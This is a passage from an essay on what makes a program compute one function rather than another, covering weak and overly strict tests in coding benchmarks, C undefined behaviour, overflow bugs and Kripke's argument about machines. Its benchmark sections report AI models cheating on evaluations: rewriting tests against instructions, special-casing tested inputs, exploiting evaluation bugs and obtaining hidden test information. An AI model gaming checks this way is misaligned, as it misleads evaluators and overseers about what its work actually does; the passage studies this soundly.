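Yu and colleagues looked for weak tests more aggressively. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the 30 highest-ranked systems on SWE-bench Verified and wrote additional tests. They began with tests for lines of code that the existing ones never ran. Then they used a version of mutation testing in which a language model writes plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, and they added tests to catch those. The new tests rejected 2,184 of the collected patches, nearly 20%. The top system's score fell from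 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place. In one task, 25 patches that would have failed on a password stored as a number passed because the original test used only a text password.

These figures depend on how thoroughly the patches are tested. UTBoost, an earlier project that also added tests to SWE-bench, rejects only 105 of the same 11,041 patches, and 2,184 may not be the final count either. SWE-bench hides its tests from the systems, so these patches did not come from a search for code that passes them, as the repair tools' patches did. Weak tests seem the likelier explanation for most of the rejected patches, although Yu and colleagues suspect that training models by rewarding them for passing tests encourages shallow fixes. Of 100 rejected patches they examined, 47 contained logic errors and 35 fixed the main case but missed others.

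Software maintainers judge patches by more than whether they pass tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers of three of the SWE-bench projects review 296 AI patches alongside human ones, without knowing which were which. METR concluded that the maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI patches that pass the tests, after adjusting for the fact that they accepted only 68% of the human patches, all of which had been accepted years before. Some patches were rejected for broken or missing functionality, but others for untidy code or for ignoring a project's conventions, so the estimate doesn't measure how many programs compute the wrong function. The AI systems also had no chance to revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor would.

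### Right programs that fail

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly because its tests reject correct solutions. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution need not share, and in 18.8% they checked for functions that the problem description never mentioned. The remaining flawed problems had various other faults.

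One of the strict tests imports a function called `get_annotation`. The person who fixed the original issue happened to choose that name, and the description doesn't mention it. A patch that solves the problem under any other name fails before the test checks what the patch does. Another task describes one fault in a root-finding routine, but the original fix corrected three, and the tests check all of them.

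OpenAI chose problems that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it amounts to 82 problems, so about 16% of the 500 would be flawed even if the other 362 were all sound.

Strict tests also change what a pass means. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description doesn't mention. The model's written reasoning mentioned that parameter and the software version that introduced it, which suggests that its training data included the release notes. A pass on such a task shows that the model had seen the human fix or something written about it. A programmer who had only the task description would probably have failed.

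OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. In separate reviews of these, AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 broken, and human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. The faults included tests that were too strict and tests that accepted incomplete work. The engineers named accepting incomplete work as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

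By then the best pass rate on those 731 tasks had reached 80.3%, or 587 tasks. If the engineers were right about the 249, only 482 tasks were sound, so the model with that score must have passed at least 105 broken ones. By the agents' lower count, it must have passed at least 56. Some of those passes may be due to weak tests, others to a good guess at an unstated detail or to exposure in training, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

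The two faults often have the same cause. Developers write a test to confirm one particular fix, and SWE-bench then uses it to judge every possible fix. Such a test may require accidental features of the original fix, and it may also miss errors that the original developer had no reason to check for. *AuraForge* (2026), a study of security tests for AI-written code, found something similar. Three of the kinds of faulty test it distinguishes result largely from writing tests against a single implementation.

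### Programs fitted to the checker

It is usually hard to tell whether a passing program does the task or merely satisfies its tests. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed this difficulty by taking coding tasks with a written description and altering the tests to contradict it. In the "one-off" version, they changed a single expected output, as if a test for the adder required 2 and 2 to give 5. In the "conflicting" version, they kept the correct test and added a contradictory one, so that 2 and 2 would have to give both 4 and 5. They told the models to follow the description, and to stop and report any test that contradicted it. No program can both follow the description and pass the altered tests, so any program that passes has departed from the task.

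GPT-5, the strongest model tested, passed 76% of the one-off tasks derived from SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. It passed only 2.9% of the one-off tasks derived from a collection of self-contained programming puzzles. Some models mostly altered the tests, although they had been instructed not to. Others wrote code that treated the tested case as an exception. Such a program resembles quus, but its exception is in a case where a test required it rather than in cases nobody had tested.

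On the conflicting version of the puzzles, GPT-5's rate was 92% with a looser prompt and 1% with the strict one. The choice of prompt hardly affected how well the models did on the original puzzles. Letting the models stop and ask for human help lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's rate much less.

Zhong and colleagues call every pass cheating, but one could object that tests are also evidence of what people want. A programmer who finds that the description and the tests disagree may reasonably suspect that the description is wrong. In one run, Claude Opus 4.1 justified following the test by saying that existing users might depend on the old behaviour, and a second model checking for cheating accepted this. Zhong and colleagues say it is unclear whether the first model had made up an excuse or misunderstood the task. The objection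 is much weaker under the strict prompt, which told the models what to do about faulty tests. Still, the description is the standard in this experiment because the experimenters gave it that authority, and the same programs would have been correct if they had given the opposite instruction.

How evaluators classify such passes can greatly change a measurement. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, that it completes half the time. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation or using a strategy that the task disallows. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run in the same set-up.

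| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The first row uses METR's usual method, but METR considers none of the three figures robust. Counting the attempts as successes gives a horizon more than 20 times as long as counting them as failures. The model's behaviour is the same either way, so the difference comes entirely from a decision about what the tasks were meant to require.

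### How far better tests help

A natural reply is that these are all problems with poor tests, and that people could write better ones and keep some of them secret so that no program can be fitted to them. Good evidence supports this. As Wang and colleagues note, Smith and colleagues showed in 2015 that tests withheld from repair tools help to expose wrong patches. When Zhong and colleagues hid the contradictory tests, the pass rate fell almost to zero. Writing good tests is also getting easier. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) reports an experiment in which five AI systems wrote tests from a problem statement and one reference solution. On the logic bugs that the official tests catch, all five came within 1.7 percentage points of those tests.

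Hiding tests mainly prevents programs from being fitted to them. SWE-bench always hid its tests, but thousands of wrong patches still passed. A hidden test may also require a function name that nobody could know. The tests also have to stay hidden, but GPT-5.6 Sol obtained information about the hidden tests in at least one task, and GPT-5.2 had evidently learned about some of the human fixes in training.

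Adding tests makes a suite less weak but can make it too strict. Yu and colleagues checked their new tests for all 500 tasks by hand and found that the tests for 53 tasks required peculiarities of the human fix. They corrected those tests before counting the 2,184 rejected patches. Without the 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, so most of the rejections don't depend on the corrections. But to find the overly strict tests, they had to judge which features of the human fix mattered, and they couldn't determine that from the fix itself. The AI auditors also needed a reference solution, and the official tests already caught the bugs in that comparison.

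The 51 patches that Wang and colleagues could not classify are harder to deal with. One of them was written for an issue reporting that a plotting library crashed when a user tried to save a figure to a file. The human fix and the AI system's patch both stop the crash, but only with the human fix does a figure loaded from the file still have access to the canvas it was drawn on. The issue doesn't mention the canvas. Anyone could write a test for this access that the AI system's patch would fail, but somebody first has to decide whether a loaded figure should have it.

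## What the program text settles

Suppose the shop finds the source code of its routine, and the only instruction in it is `return a + b`. This line covers every pair of numbers, including those nobody has typed in. It excludes quus only if its "+" stands for addition, in which case a program for quus would need a further instruction for numbers of 57 or more. What "+" stands for depends on the programming language.

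### One expression, several functions

Many languages store integers in a fixed number of bits. A signed 32-bit integer can range from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1 (2,147,483,647). The sum of two such integers can fall outside that range. Programmers call this overflow, and languages have different rules for handling it.

| Language and type | What `return a + b` gives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| C, 32-bit `int` | The sum if it is in range; otherwise the C standard sets no requirement | 2³¹ − 1 plus 1 may give anything |
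| C, 32-bit `unsigned int` | The remainder when the sum is divided by 2³² | 2³² − 1 plus 1 gives 0 |
| Java, `int` | The sum, wrapped round into the range from −2³¹ to 2³¹ − 1 | 2³¹ − 1 plus 1 gives −2³¹ |
| Python, `int` | The sum, however large, if the memory suffices | 2⁵³ plus 1 gives 2⁵³ + 1 |
| JavaScript, ordinary numbers | The sum, rounded to the nearest number the format can hold | 2⁵³ plus 1 gives 2⁵³ |

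Java keeps the low-order bits of the true sum, according to the language specification quoted in Richardson's *Integer Overflows*. In binary, 2³¹ − 1 is a 0 followed by 31 ones. Adding 1 gives a 1 followed by 31 zeros, which represents −2³¹ in Java's format. JavaScript's format holds every whole number up to 2⁵³ but only the even ones just above that. 2⁵³ + 1 falls halfway between two of these numbers, and the rule for ties rounds it to 2⁵³. According to Rosetta Code's *Integer overflow*, Ada raises an exception when a sum is outside the range, so the program does not continue with a wrong result.

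All these versions return 125 for 68 and 57. If the shop counts in pence, Java's version is right for every total up to £21,474,836.47, so the staff will never see it fail. Yet it differs from addition on exactly a quarter of all pairs of Java integers, or 2⁶² pairs. The programmer Jimmy Miller, in *Programming Languages as Technical Artifacts*, suggests thinking of quus as something like 32-bit addition. The comparison is good, except that thousands of programmers write wrapping addition every day and call it adding, while nobody would write quus by accident.

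The type of the inputs matters too. In Python and JavaScript, "+" also joins pieces of text. If the till passes on what the clerk typed without converting it to numbers, 68 and 57 give 6857.

### Where a language gets its rules

Written standards give the rules of C and Java, mostly in careful English. Theorists also define languages mathematically, in one of two main ways.

An operational semantics gives rules for running a program step by step. One rule replaces a variable with its value, so if a is 68 and b is 57, a + b becomes 68 + b and then 68 + 57. Another rule replaces two numbers joined by "+" with their sum, which gives 125. For Java, the second rule would use the wrapped sum instead.

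A denotational semantics assigns a mathematical object to each expression without describing any steps. If ⟦e⟧(s) is the value of the expression e when the variables have the values listed in s, the clause for addition is:

⟦a + b⟧(s) = ⟦a⟧(s) + ⟦b⟧(s)

The first "+" is a symbol in the program. The second is ordinary mathematical addition, which the reader must already understand. For Java, the right-hand side would be wrap(⟦a⟧(s) + ⟦b⟧(s)), where "wrap" adds or subtracts 2³² if needed to bring the result into range.

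If a language has both kinds of definition and they disagree, somebody has to decide which one to correct. *Computational Intention* (Turner 2020) describes a disagreement of this kind over the lambda calculus, a miniature language that the logician Alonzo Church introduced in the 1930s. Some theorists think its rules of computation define it, so any mathematical model has to respect them. Dana Scott, who invented an important kind of model for it, seems to have thought that the models come first and that the rules have no meaning without them.

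Most working programmers consult neither kind of definition. To find out what a line of Python means, they run it in CPython, the standard implementation. Miller, summarising an article by Turner, objects that CPython can't be what gives Python its meaning, because CPython can have bugs. If a new release gave 126 for 68 + 57, its developers would fix it rather than announce that "+" now meant something else. But if the release itself defined what "+" means, they would have no grounds for calling it faulty.

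One reply is that some languages have no other standard. Miller cites the programmer Laurence Tratt, who points out that BASIC has no single specification and that its implementations differ substantially. When a language has only an implementation, its developers still call some results bugs, based on the manual, the way the rest of the language works, or what users expect. Results that nobody complains about become the rule by default.

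People could also declare a particular release the standard. On Turner's account, a definition becomes a specification when somebody takes it to govern a program, and nothing obvious prevents people from treating an implementation the same way. That release would have no bugs, and if it gave 126 for 68 + 57, 126 would be right. People would still have to decide which of its features count, since hardly anyone would want its speed at addition to be part of the language. The argument from bugs therefore shows that an implementation has no authority merely because it runs, but not that people cannot give it authority.

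### Gaps in the rules

Complete rules can settle what a program does even if nobody can work it out. Suppose a routine looks through the even numbers above 2 for one that is not the sum of two primes, and returns a + b only when it has found one. Rules with unbounded integers and memory settle whether the routine ever returns anything. Nobody knows the answer, because it depends on Goldbach's conjecture, which mathematicians have neither proved nor refuted.

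C's rules are deliberately incomplete. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) count 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, for which the 1999 standard sets no requirements. In 52 other cases, such as the order in which a program evaluates a function's arguments, the compiler may choose among several options. Another 114 matters, including the size of an `int`, depend on the implementation. On some small processors an `int` has only 16 bits, so the total price of two £200 items, in pence, would overflow.

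The lack of any requirement has consequences that surprise many programmers. Suppose the shop's programmer is worried about overflow and writes this in C:

```
if (a + b < a) return -1;
return a + b;
```

Prices are never negative, so a true total is never less than a. She expects a sum that is too large to wrap round to a negative number, as it would in Java. For 2,000,000,000 and 1,000,000,000 the wrapped sum is −1,294,967,296, and the first line would then return −1 to signal an error. But a compiler may remove that line, for the following reasons:

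1. Signed overflow is undefined, so the translated program may do anything for inputs that cause it.
2. The translation therefore only has to be right for inputs whose sum does not overflow.
3. For those inputs, a + b < a is true exactly when b < 0, so the compiler may put the shorter test in its place.
4. If other parts of the program guarantee that b is never negative, the test always fails, and the compiler may delete the whole line.

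The program would then probably display −1,294,967,296, the result she wanted to catch. She could have written `if (b > INT_MAX - a)` instead, where `INT_MAX` is the largest `int`. This subtraction cannot overflow if prices are never negative.

A compiler need not fill this gap with a consistent rule of its own, such as wrapping. Yang and colleagues found that recent versions of three compilers treated x + 1 > x as true for every x, but also gave the smallest `int` as the result of adding 1 to the largest. No single value for that sum fits both results. According to GNU's *Basics of Integer Overflow*, the program can even misbehave before the overflow occurs. So for such inputs the text determines no function, whether addition or something else.

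In *Towards Optimization-Safe Systems* (2013), Wang, Zeldovich and colleagues measured how common the problem was. They gave twelve C compilers a check of the form x + 100 < x, and the current versions of eight deleted it. Two did so even at the lowest level of optimisation. They then built a tool to find code that a compiler may remove or simplify under the rules of C, but not under those of an imaginary dialect in which overflow wraps and other undefined operations also have definite results. It found at least one instance in 3,471 of the 8,575 packages containing C or C++ code in Debian, a collection of free software. The instances involved signed overflow in 780 packages and null pointers, which refer to no valid object, in 2,800.

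The total includes some checks that were redundant and others that no compiler of the time removed. But developers of various systems confirmed and fixed 160 bugs that the tool had helped to find. One was in the Postgres database, which crashed on some machines when a user divided −2⁶³ by −1. The Postgres developers had tried that division in 2006 and decided it "seemed OK". Wang and colleagues believe the developers had tested it on a 32-bit processor, where the result wrapped. A test of an undefined case is evidence only about the compiler and machine used, and another machine may behave differently without either machine being faulty.

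Programmers in the 2013 study called such deletions baffling, and compiler writers replied that the standard allows them. The compiler writers are right about what the text determines, although the purpose of a check like the shop's is obvious to any reader. Whether C should have these gaps is a separate question. Popescu and Lopes (2025) explain in *Exploiting Undefined Behavior in C/C++ Programs for Optimization* that C's designers left signed overflow undefined because processors then represented negative numbers in different ways, and the designers wanted addition to take a single instruction on any of them. All modern processors use the same representation, but compiler writers have since found that the gaps help them make programs faster.

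Popescu and Lopes tested how much speed programs gain when LLVM, a widely used compiler, exploits undefined behaviour. They switched off 18 ways in which it does so and found that the overall gains were minimal across 24 programs and three kinds of processor, though a few programs ran several per cent slower. One of the switches, `-fwrapv`, makes signed overflow wrap, so the shop's check works as the programmer expected. The switch is usually in a separate file of build instructions, so two people can compile the same text with the same compiler and get programs that compute different things.

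### When the compiler is wrong

A compiler that deletes the overflow check follows the rules, but compilers also break them. Yang and colleagues describe a short C function that checks whether 1 is greater than 255. The compiler supplied with one version of Ubuntu Linux translated it into a program that returned true.

"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" describes Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs for testing compilers. The programs avoid undefined and unspecified behaviour, so each has only one correct result on a given type of machine. The researchers compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's result differed from the rest, that compiler was probably at fault. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated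 others.

The majority vote served as an oracle, but the standard determined the correct output, so the vote would have been wrong if every compiler had made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers give the same wrong output, and they manually checked the programs that exposed bugs.

CompCert, a compiler whose developers had proved much of it correct, did far better. Csmith found errors in the parts without a proof, and a case where the mathematical description of a processor omitted a limit on the size of a number. After the developers extended the proof, about six years of processor time testing the early 2011 version turned up no further wrong translations. More recently, Popescu and Lopes used a tool that tries to prove, for each program it compiles, that the optimised version is faithful to the original. They found two more bugs in LLVM while compiling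 their test programs.

When the shop runs its routine, it therefore tests more than the routine. As Turner notes, a run also involves the compiler, the operating system and the hardware, which can have faults of its own.

### A search that was right for ideal integers

Sometimes the text and the compiler both do what the rules require, but the programmer was thinking of different rules. The best-known case is binary search, a method for finding an item in a sorted list. The program looks at the middle item, discards the half that cannot contain the target, and repeats this with the other half. To find the middle, it adds the lowest and highest remaining positions and divides by two:

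```
int mid = (low + high) / 2;
```

In *Programming Pearls* (1986), Jon Bentley proved a version of this program correct and then tested it. Twenty years later, Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that Bentley's version contained a bug. Bloch's own version, written for Java's standard library, also contained a bug, which went unnoticed for about nine years until it broke somebody's program.

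Suppose the list has 1,500,000,001 items, at positions 0 to 1,500,000,000. The program first checks position 750,000,000. If the target is further on, `low` becomes 750,000,001, and the sum of `low` and `high` is 2,250,000,001. That is more than 2³¹ − 1, so in Java it wraps to −2,044,967,295. Half of this is a negative position, which doesn't exist, so the program stops with an error. In C, the result is unpredictable. This affects only lists of about a billion items or more, which Bloch remarks were inconceivable in the 1980s.

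Bentley described the line as setting the middle position to the average of the other two, rounded down. That is true for mathematical integers and for Python's, but not for an `int` in C or Java. One of Bloch's repairs is `low + ((high - low) / 2)`. The old and new expressions always give the same position for ideal integers and differ only in machine arithmetic, so a proof about ideal integers gives no reason to prefer either.

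Bloch's first repair for C was also wrong. It added the two signed numbers and then converted the result to an unsigned one. Any overflow would happen before the conversion, and signed overflow is undefined in C. A reader at Nokia pointed this out, and in 2008 Bloch changed the line to convert both numbers before adding them.

Factor Language Blog's *Nearly All Binary Searches and Mergesorts are Broken* (2006) blamed languages like C and Java, rather than programmers, because the integers in those languages don't behave like mathematical integers. With unbounded integers, Bentley's line needs no repair. Both sides agreed on what the program did in Java with a list of a billion and a half items. They disagreed about whether to change the program text or the language's rules, and that disagreement arose only because both sides thought a search should find things in long lists too.

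A program's text and the rules of its language, where those rules are complete, fix its program function, the mapping from inputs to outputs. They don't show which outputs, if any, are mistakes. Addition that wraps, for example, isn't always a mistake, because programmers often want it when they write checksums, which detect errors in stored data. If the shop's routine contains the leftover line that returns 5 for large numbers, it computes quus without breaking any rule of C or Python.

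Turner imagines somebody who finds a program on a scrap of paper, runs it a few times and forms a theory of what it computes. If a later run contradicts the theory, she revises the theory, not the program. If she had treated the theory as a specification, she would have changed the program instead. The shop's new owner could do either when she reaches the line with the 5. If the routine is named `add_prices`, that may give her a clue, but the program would produce the same outputs if the routine were named `score_hand`.

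## What the physical machine settles

Suppose the shop's new owner has only the till and no source code. Kripke argued that the till's circuits can't settle which function the routine computes, even though they behave the same way whatever anybody calls it. He made the argument in "Lessons on Functionalism and Automata", a lecture he gave in Austria in August 1984. The Saul Kripke Center's *Archive* holds the lecture, and Burgess describes it from a transcript. Kripke's target was functionalism, the theory that a mental state is defined by the role it plays and not by what it is made of. Functionalists often compare the mind to a program and the brain to the computer that runs it. Kripke asked what makes it true that even an ordinary computer is running one program and not another.

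### Kripke's argument

Kripke took multiplication as his example. Brains and computers have limited storage, so a realistic model of either is a finite automaton (also called a finite-state machine). Such a machine can add numbers of any length, as the serial adder does, but none can multiply numbers of any length. So no brain or computer multiplies under the obvious definition, which requires a device to return the product of any two numbers we give it.

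For example, a device with 100 states cannot multiply 2¹⁰¹ by itself if it receives the two numbers one column at a time, lowest bit first, and outputs one bit of the product for each column. In binary, 2¹⁰¹ is a 1 followed by 101 zeros, and the product is a 1 followed by 202 zeros. After the column with the two ones, the device receives only zeros, and it has to output exactly 100 more zeros before the final 1. Because it has only 100 states, it must have been in some state twice by the end of those 100 columns. Its input never changes, so it repeats what it did between those two visits and outputs zeros forever. Brains and computers also have finitely many states, so if multiplying meant returning the product in every case, none of them would ever have multiplied anything.

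We could instead say that the device runs the program of a Turing machine, which has unlimited storage. Kripke thought "Turing program" would be a better name, because a Turing machine is an abstract object and not a piece of equipment. Real equipment can run such a program only imperfectly. It occasionally gives a wrong answer, and one day it stops working. Its record therefore won't match multiplication everywhere, and where it does match, it also fits other functions. Burgess calls one of them nultiplication:

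- x nultiplied by y = x × y, if x and y are both less than N
- x nultiplied by y = 0, otherwise

He sets N at some power of 10 "safely greater" than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. The margin must be wide, because common estimates of that number are around 10⁸⁰ and encryption software routinely multiplies numbers with hundreds of digits. But we can make N so large that no machine will ever receive a number that big.

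The remaining answer is that the device would return the product if it didn't malfunction. Kripke's response, which Burgess considers the most crucial point in the lecture, is that a device malfunctions if it fails to do what it is supposed to do, and "supposed to" is not a concept in physics. Whether the device malfunctions as an implementation of a particular program may be a physical matter. If the till shows 5 for 68 and 57, it malfunctions as an adder but works as a machine for quus. If it shows 125, the reverse is true. Buechner's *Not Even Computing Machines Can Follow Rules* (2011) describes the result as a circle. We can't say which function a machine computes until we idealise its behaviour by ignoring its breakdowns, but we can't tell which events are breakdowns until we know which function it computes.

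### Two machines built alike

Many people would open the till to see which function it computes. Feser (2012) explained the argument in a blog post, *Kripke contra computationalism*, and several readers objected that a computer's wiring shows whether it adds. One of them, a former programmer, was sure that if we found a calculator on an alien planet, we could work out whether it was "an adding or a quadding machine".

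The circuit rules out many of the rival functions that fit a record of tests. A machine that computes quus, for example, needs a part that compares the numbers with 57, and a plain chain of adder cells has no such part. An engineer who traces the wires can predict what the till will show for 68 and 57 without trying it, as long as its parts keep behaving as they do now.

But the physical machine doesn't settle whether the till is as it should be. Suppose a factory makes tills for the shop and scoring machines for the games company. A scoring machine is a till with one extra part, a comparator, which changes the output to 5 if either number is 57 or more. If a worker forgets to fit the comparator, that scoring machine is physically identical to a till, and both show 125 for 68 and 57. The till is working and the scoring machine is faulty, but nobody could discover this by examining the two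 machines.

The same goes for parts that melt or stick. One of Feser's readers points out that a fuse is designed to blow, in reply to an imagined objection that nobody designs a machine to blow its circuits. Whether a thin wire has failed when it melts under a heavy current depends on whether it was meant to carry that current or to serve as a fuse.

Burgess reports two of Kripke's doubts about the idea that a machine computes the simplest function that fits its behaviour: nobody had worked out the relevant measure of simplicity, and a human measure would itself need interpreting. Burgess also asks how Kripke would answer followers of the philosopher David Lewis, who hold that some distinctions belong to reality itself. On their view, addition might be a more natural function than its rivals, whatever people find simple. Burgess can only respond with an "incredulous stare". Even if they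 are right, the scoring machine remains a problem. Addition is the simplest and most natural description of what it does, so by this standard it would be a perfectly good adder, even though the games company would still send it back.

Floridi and colleagues distinguish two ways for an artefact to malfunction. It dysfunctions if it doesn't do what it is supposed to, like the scoring machine without its comparator. It misfunctions if it does its job but also has an unintended and undesirable effect, like a till that adds correctly but gives the cashier electric shocks. They argue that software can't dysfunction, because any failure to do its job comes from a mistake in its design, and it may even correctly carry out a design that nobody intended.

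### Which voltage counts as 1

So far we have assumed that we know which numbers enter the machine and which come out. Inside the till there are only voltages, and somebody has to decide which of them stand for 0 and which for 1.

In *The indeterminacy of computation*, Fresco, Copeland and Wolf (2021) describe an electronic gate with two inputs and one output. Each of the three carries either a low voltage, between 0.2 and 0.7 volts, or a high one, between 1.0 and 1.5 volts. The output is high only if both inputs are high. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example around 1950.

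| Voltages in | Voltage out | If high means 1 | If high means 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low, low | Low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| Low, high | Low | 0 and 1 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| High, low | Low | 1 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 1 give 1 |
| High, high | High | 1 and 1 give 1 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

Consider a logic gate that outputs a high voltage when both inputs are high and a low voltage otherwise. If high means 1, it is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. If high means 0, it is an OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one input is 1. Even though nothing has broken and we know everything about how the gate responds, we can't say which of the two functions it computes.

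Adders are built from such gates. The simplest is the half adder, which adds two bits, a and b, and outputs a sum bit and a carry. According to MSOE's lecture slides *Full Adder*, the carry is a AND b, and the sum bit is 1 if exactly one of the inputs is 1. If we swap the labels on every wire, the carry becomes a OR b, and the sum bit is 1 if the inputs are equal. Two zeros then give 1, a one and a zero give 2, and two ones give 3, so the half adder now computes a + b + 1.

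A full adder, the cell used in a ripple-carry adder, also takes in a carry from its neighbour. UC Davis's *"FA" Function in CMOS* states its behaviour as an equation, where x, y and z are the inputs, c is the carry out and s is the sum bit:

x + y + z = 2c + s

Swapping the labels replaces each bit b with 1 − b. The three inputs then add up to 3 − (x + y + z), which equals 3 − 2c − s, or 2(1 − c) + (1 − s). The swapped bits satisfy the same equation, so the circuit is a full adder under either labelling.

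Logicians call a function self-dual if this swap leaves it unchanged. Fresco and colleagues point out that any circuit made entirely of self-dual parts is self-dual too. But such functions are rare. Among functions with two inputs and one output, 4 of 16 are self-dual, and each copies or reverses one input. With three inputs, 16 of 256 are self-dual, including both outputs of the full adder. With five inputs, one in 65,536 is.

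A till built from full adders has the same problem. The rightmost cell has no neighbour to send it a carry, so the designer connects that input permanently to the low voltage, which stands for 0. If the labels are swapped, low stands for 1, and the adder's output is always one more than the sum of its inputs. In an adder with eight cells, the voltages that we read as 68 + 57 = 125 become, under the other labelling, inputs of 187 and 198 and an output of 386, although their sum is 385.

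The staff never face this choice, because they type 68 on numbered keys and read 125 on a screen. The connections between the keys, the circuit and the screen make it natural to read the voltages in one way. But the same question then arises for the numerals, which stand for numbers only because people use them that way.

Fresco and colleagues extend the point to devices without separate high and low ranges. A box that takes in 1 volt and 2 volts and puts out 3 volts is adding if the voltages stand for themselves, but multiplying if they stand for logarithms to base 10, because the inputs are then 10 and 100 and the output is 1,000. They argue that the same is true of part of a nerve cell that helps locusts escape from approaching objects. To decide whether that part adds or multiplies, they say, researchers have to look beyond the cell's own inputs and outputs, for example at neighbouring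 structures.

The philosopher Joe Dewhurst proposes identifying a computation with the voltages themselves, which would avoid the problem. Fresco and colleagues object that two AND gates would then compute different functions if one ran on 0 to 10 volts and the other on 50 to 100. An electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would also compute different functions. This seems a serious drawback, since we call both of them AND gates to say what they have in common.

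### What different accounts add

On the simplest version of the standard account of physical computation, a machine computes a function if we can map its physical states to inputs and outputs so that its behaviour follows the function. This standard is far too easy to meet. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that, by this standard, every ordinary object implements every finite automaton. For example, a rock warming in the sun passes through a long series of slightly different states. To match an automaton that cycles through green, amber and red, we can label the rock's first state green, the next amber and the next red, then repeat the labels for the states that follow.

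Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, replies that implementing an automaton takes much more than this. The object's parts must be connected so that it would also have made the right transitions from states it happened not to be in. Unlike the rock, a till meets this condition for adding, because it would have shown the right sum if the clerk had pressed different keys.

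Buechner, as Feser reports him, thinks counterfactuals can't help against Kripke, because a claim about what the machine would have done if it hadn't malfunctioned presupposes a program. That is a fair objection to counterfactuals about malfunction, but it doesn't apply to what the till would have shown if the clerk had pressed 6 instead of 5, which is an ordinary physical question. Causal accounts can use such facts to exclude most rivals. But the same facts are true of the till and of the scoring machine without its comparator, so whatever a causal account implies about one, it implies about the other.

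Stabler (1987), in *Kripke on functionalism and automata*, defends the standard account more directly, holding that a "very minor and natural elaboration" of it avoids the circle. One such elaboration would specify in physical terms the conditions in which the machine has to follow the function, such as a supply of 5 volts and a temperature below 70°C. These conditions don't mention a program, so it isn't circular to say that the till adds whenever they hold. But the till also behaves in some definite way at 90°C, perhaps showing 5 for every large sum. Both behaviours are physical facts, so calling the cool one normal and the hot one a fault requires a further reason, such as that the designer meant the till for a shop counter.

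Some numbers are too long for the till to hold. No change of temperature will make it add those, so we have to imagine it with more storage. The natural way to extend a ripple-carry adder is to attach more of the same cells, which gives addition rather than some relative of multiplication. That is a good reason to call the circuit an adder, but the same reasoning applies equally well to the faulty scoring machine.

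Other accounts appeal to something beyond the machine's present physical state. On Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account, a computer is a mechanism whose function is to process its inputs according to a rule, and such functions can come from design or from natural selection. This gives the right answer about the two machines, because the factory built one to add and the other to score hands. Whether selection can determine a function so precisely is less clear. Buechner objects that for any program selection might have given us, another has equal survival value. For example, if an animal's ancestors never met a group of 57 or more, those that used plus to judge numbers did no better than those that used quus.

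A defender could answer that selection preserved a mechanism, and that a mechanism with nothing in it that treats large numbers differently was not selected for computing quus. This is plausible, but it doesn't decide between rivals that need no extra part, such as the two readings of the gate, or functions that differ only for numbers too large for any brain to hold.

Mark Sprevak and Oron Shagrir defend semantic accounts, on which what a machine computes depends on what its states represent. Shagrir's example is a gate with three voltage levels. It outputs the high level if both inputs are high, the low level if both are low, and the middle level otherwise. It is an OR gate if we group the middle level with high, and an AND gate if we group it with low. In one version, the gate controls a robot arm. We would call the gate an OR gate if the arm moves when either sensor is active, and an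 AND gate if the arm moves only when both are.

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir*, a philosopher who regards representational content as a gloss on the computation reports Shagrir's objection that the description of the computation would then be partly a gloss too. Fresco and colleagues object that semantic accounts need a theory of representation, and philosophers don't agree on one. For the till, we can say that high voltage means 1 because its designers adopted that convention, but the scoring machine's designers adopted the same one. Both machines represent 68, 57 and 125 in the same way, so we can't tell from representation alone which of them is faulty.

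The normative account, associated with Turner, starts from that difference. It holds that a machine is right or wrong relative to a description that people have given authority over it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits William Duncan with observing that a program can serve as that description for a machine, as a specification does for the program. If a factory orders a scoring machine, 125 is the wrong output for 68 and 57 because of the order, not because of anything in the machine's circuits.

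*Computational Implementation* (2016) says that a computational model is mainly a blueprint for building things in computer science, but a hypothesis about something that already exists in psychology. It argues that models are still essentially descriptive in both fields, since an engineer also wants the model to describe the machine accurately. That is true, but only the engineer's model is also a standard that the thing it describes should meet.

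### Fetzer and the limits of proof

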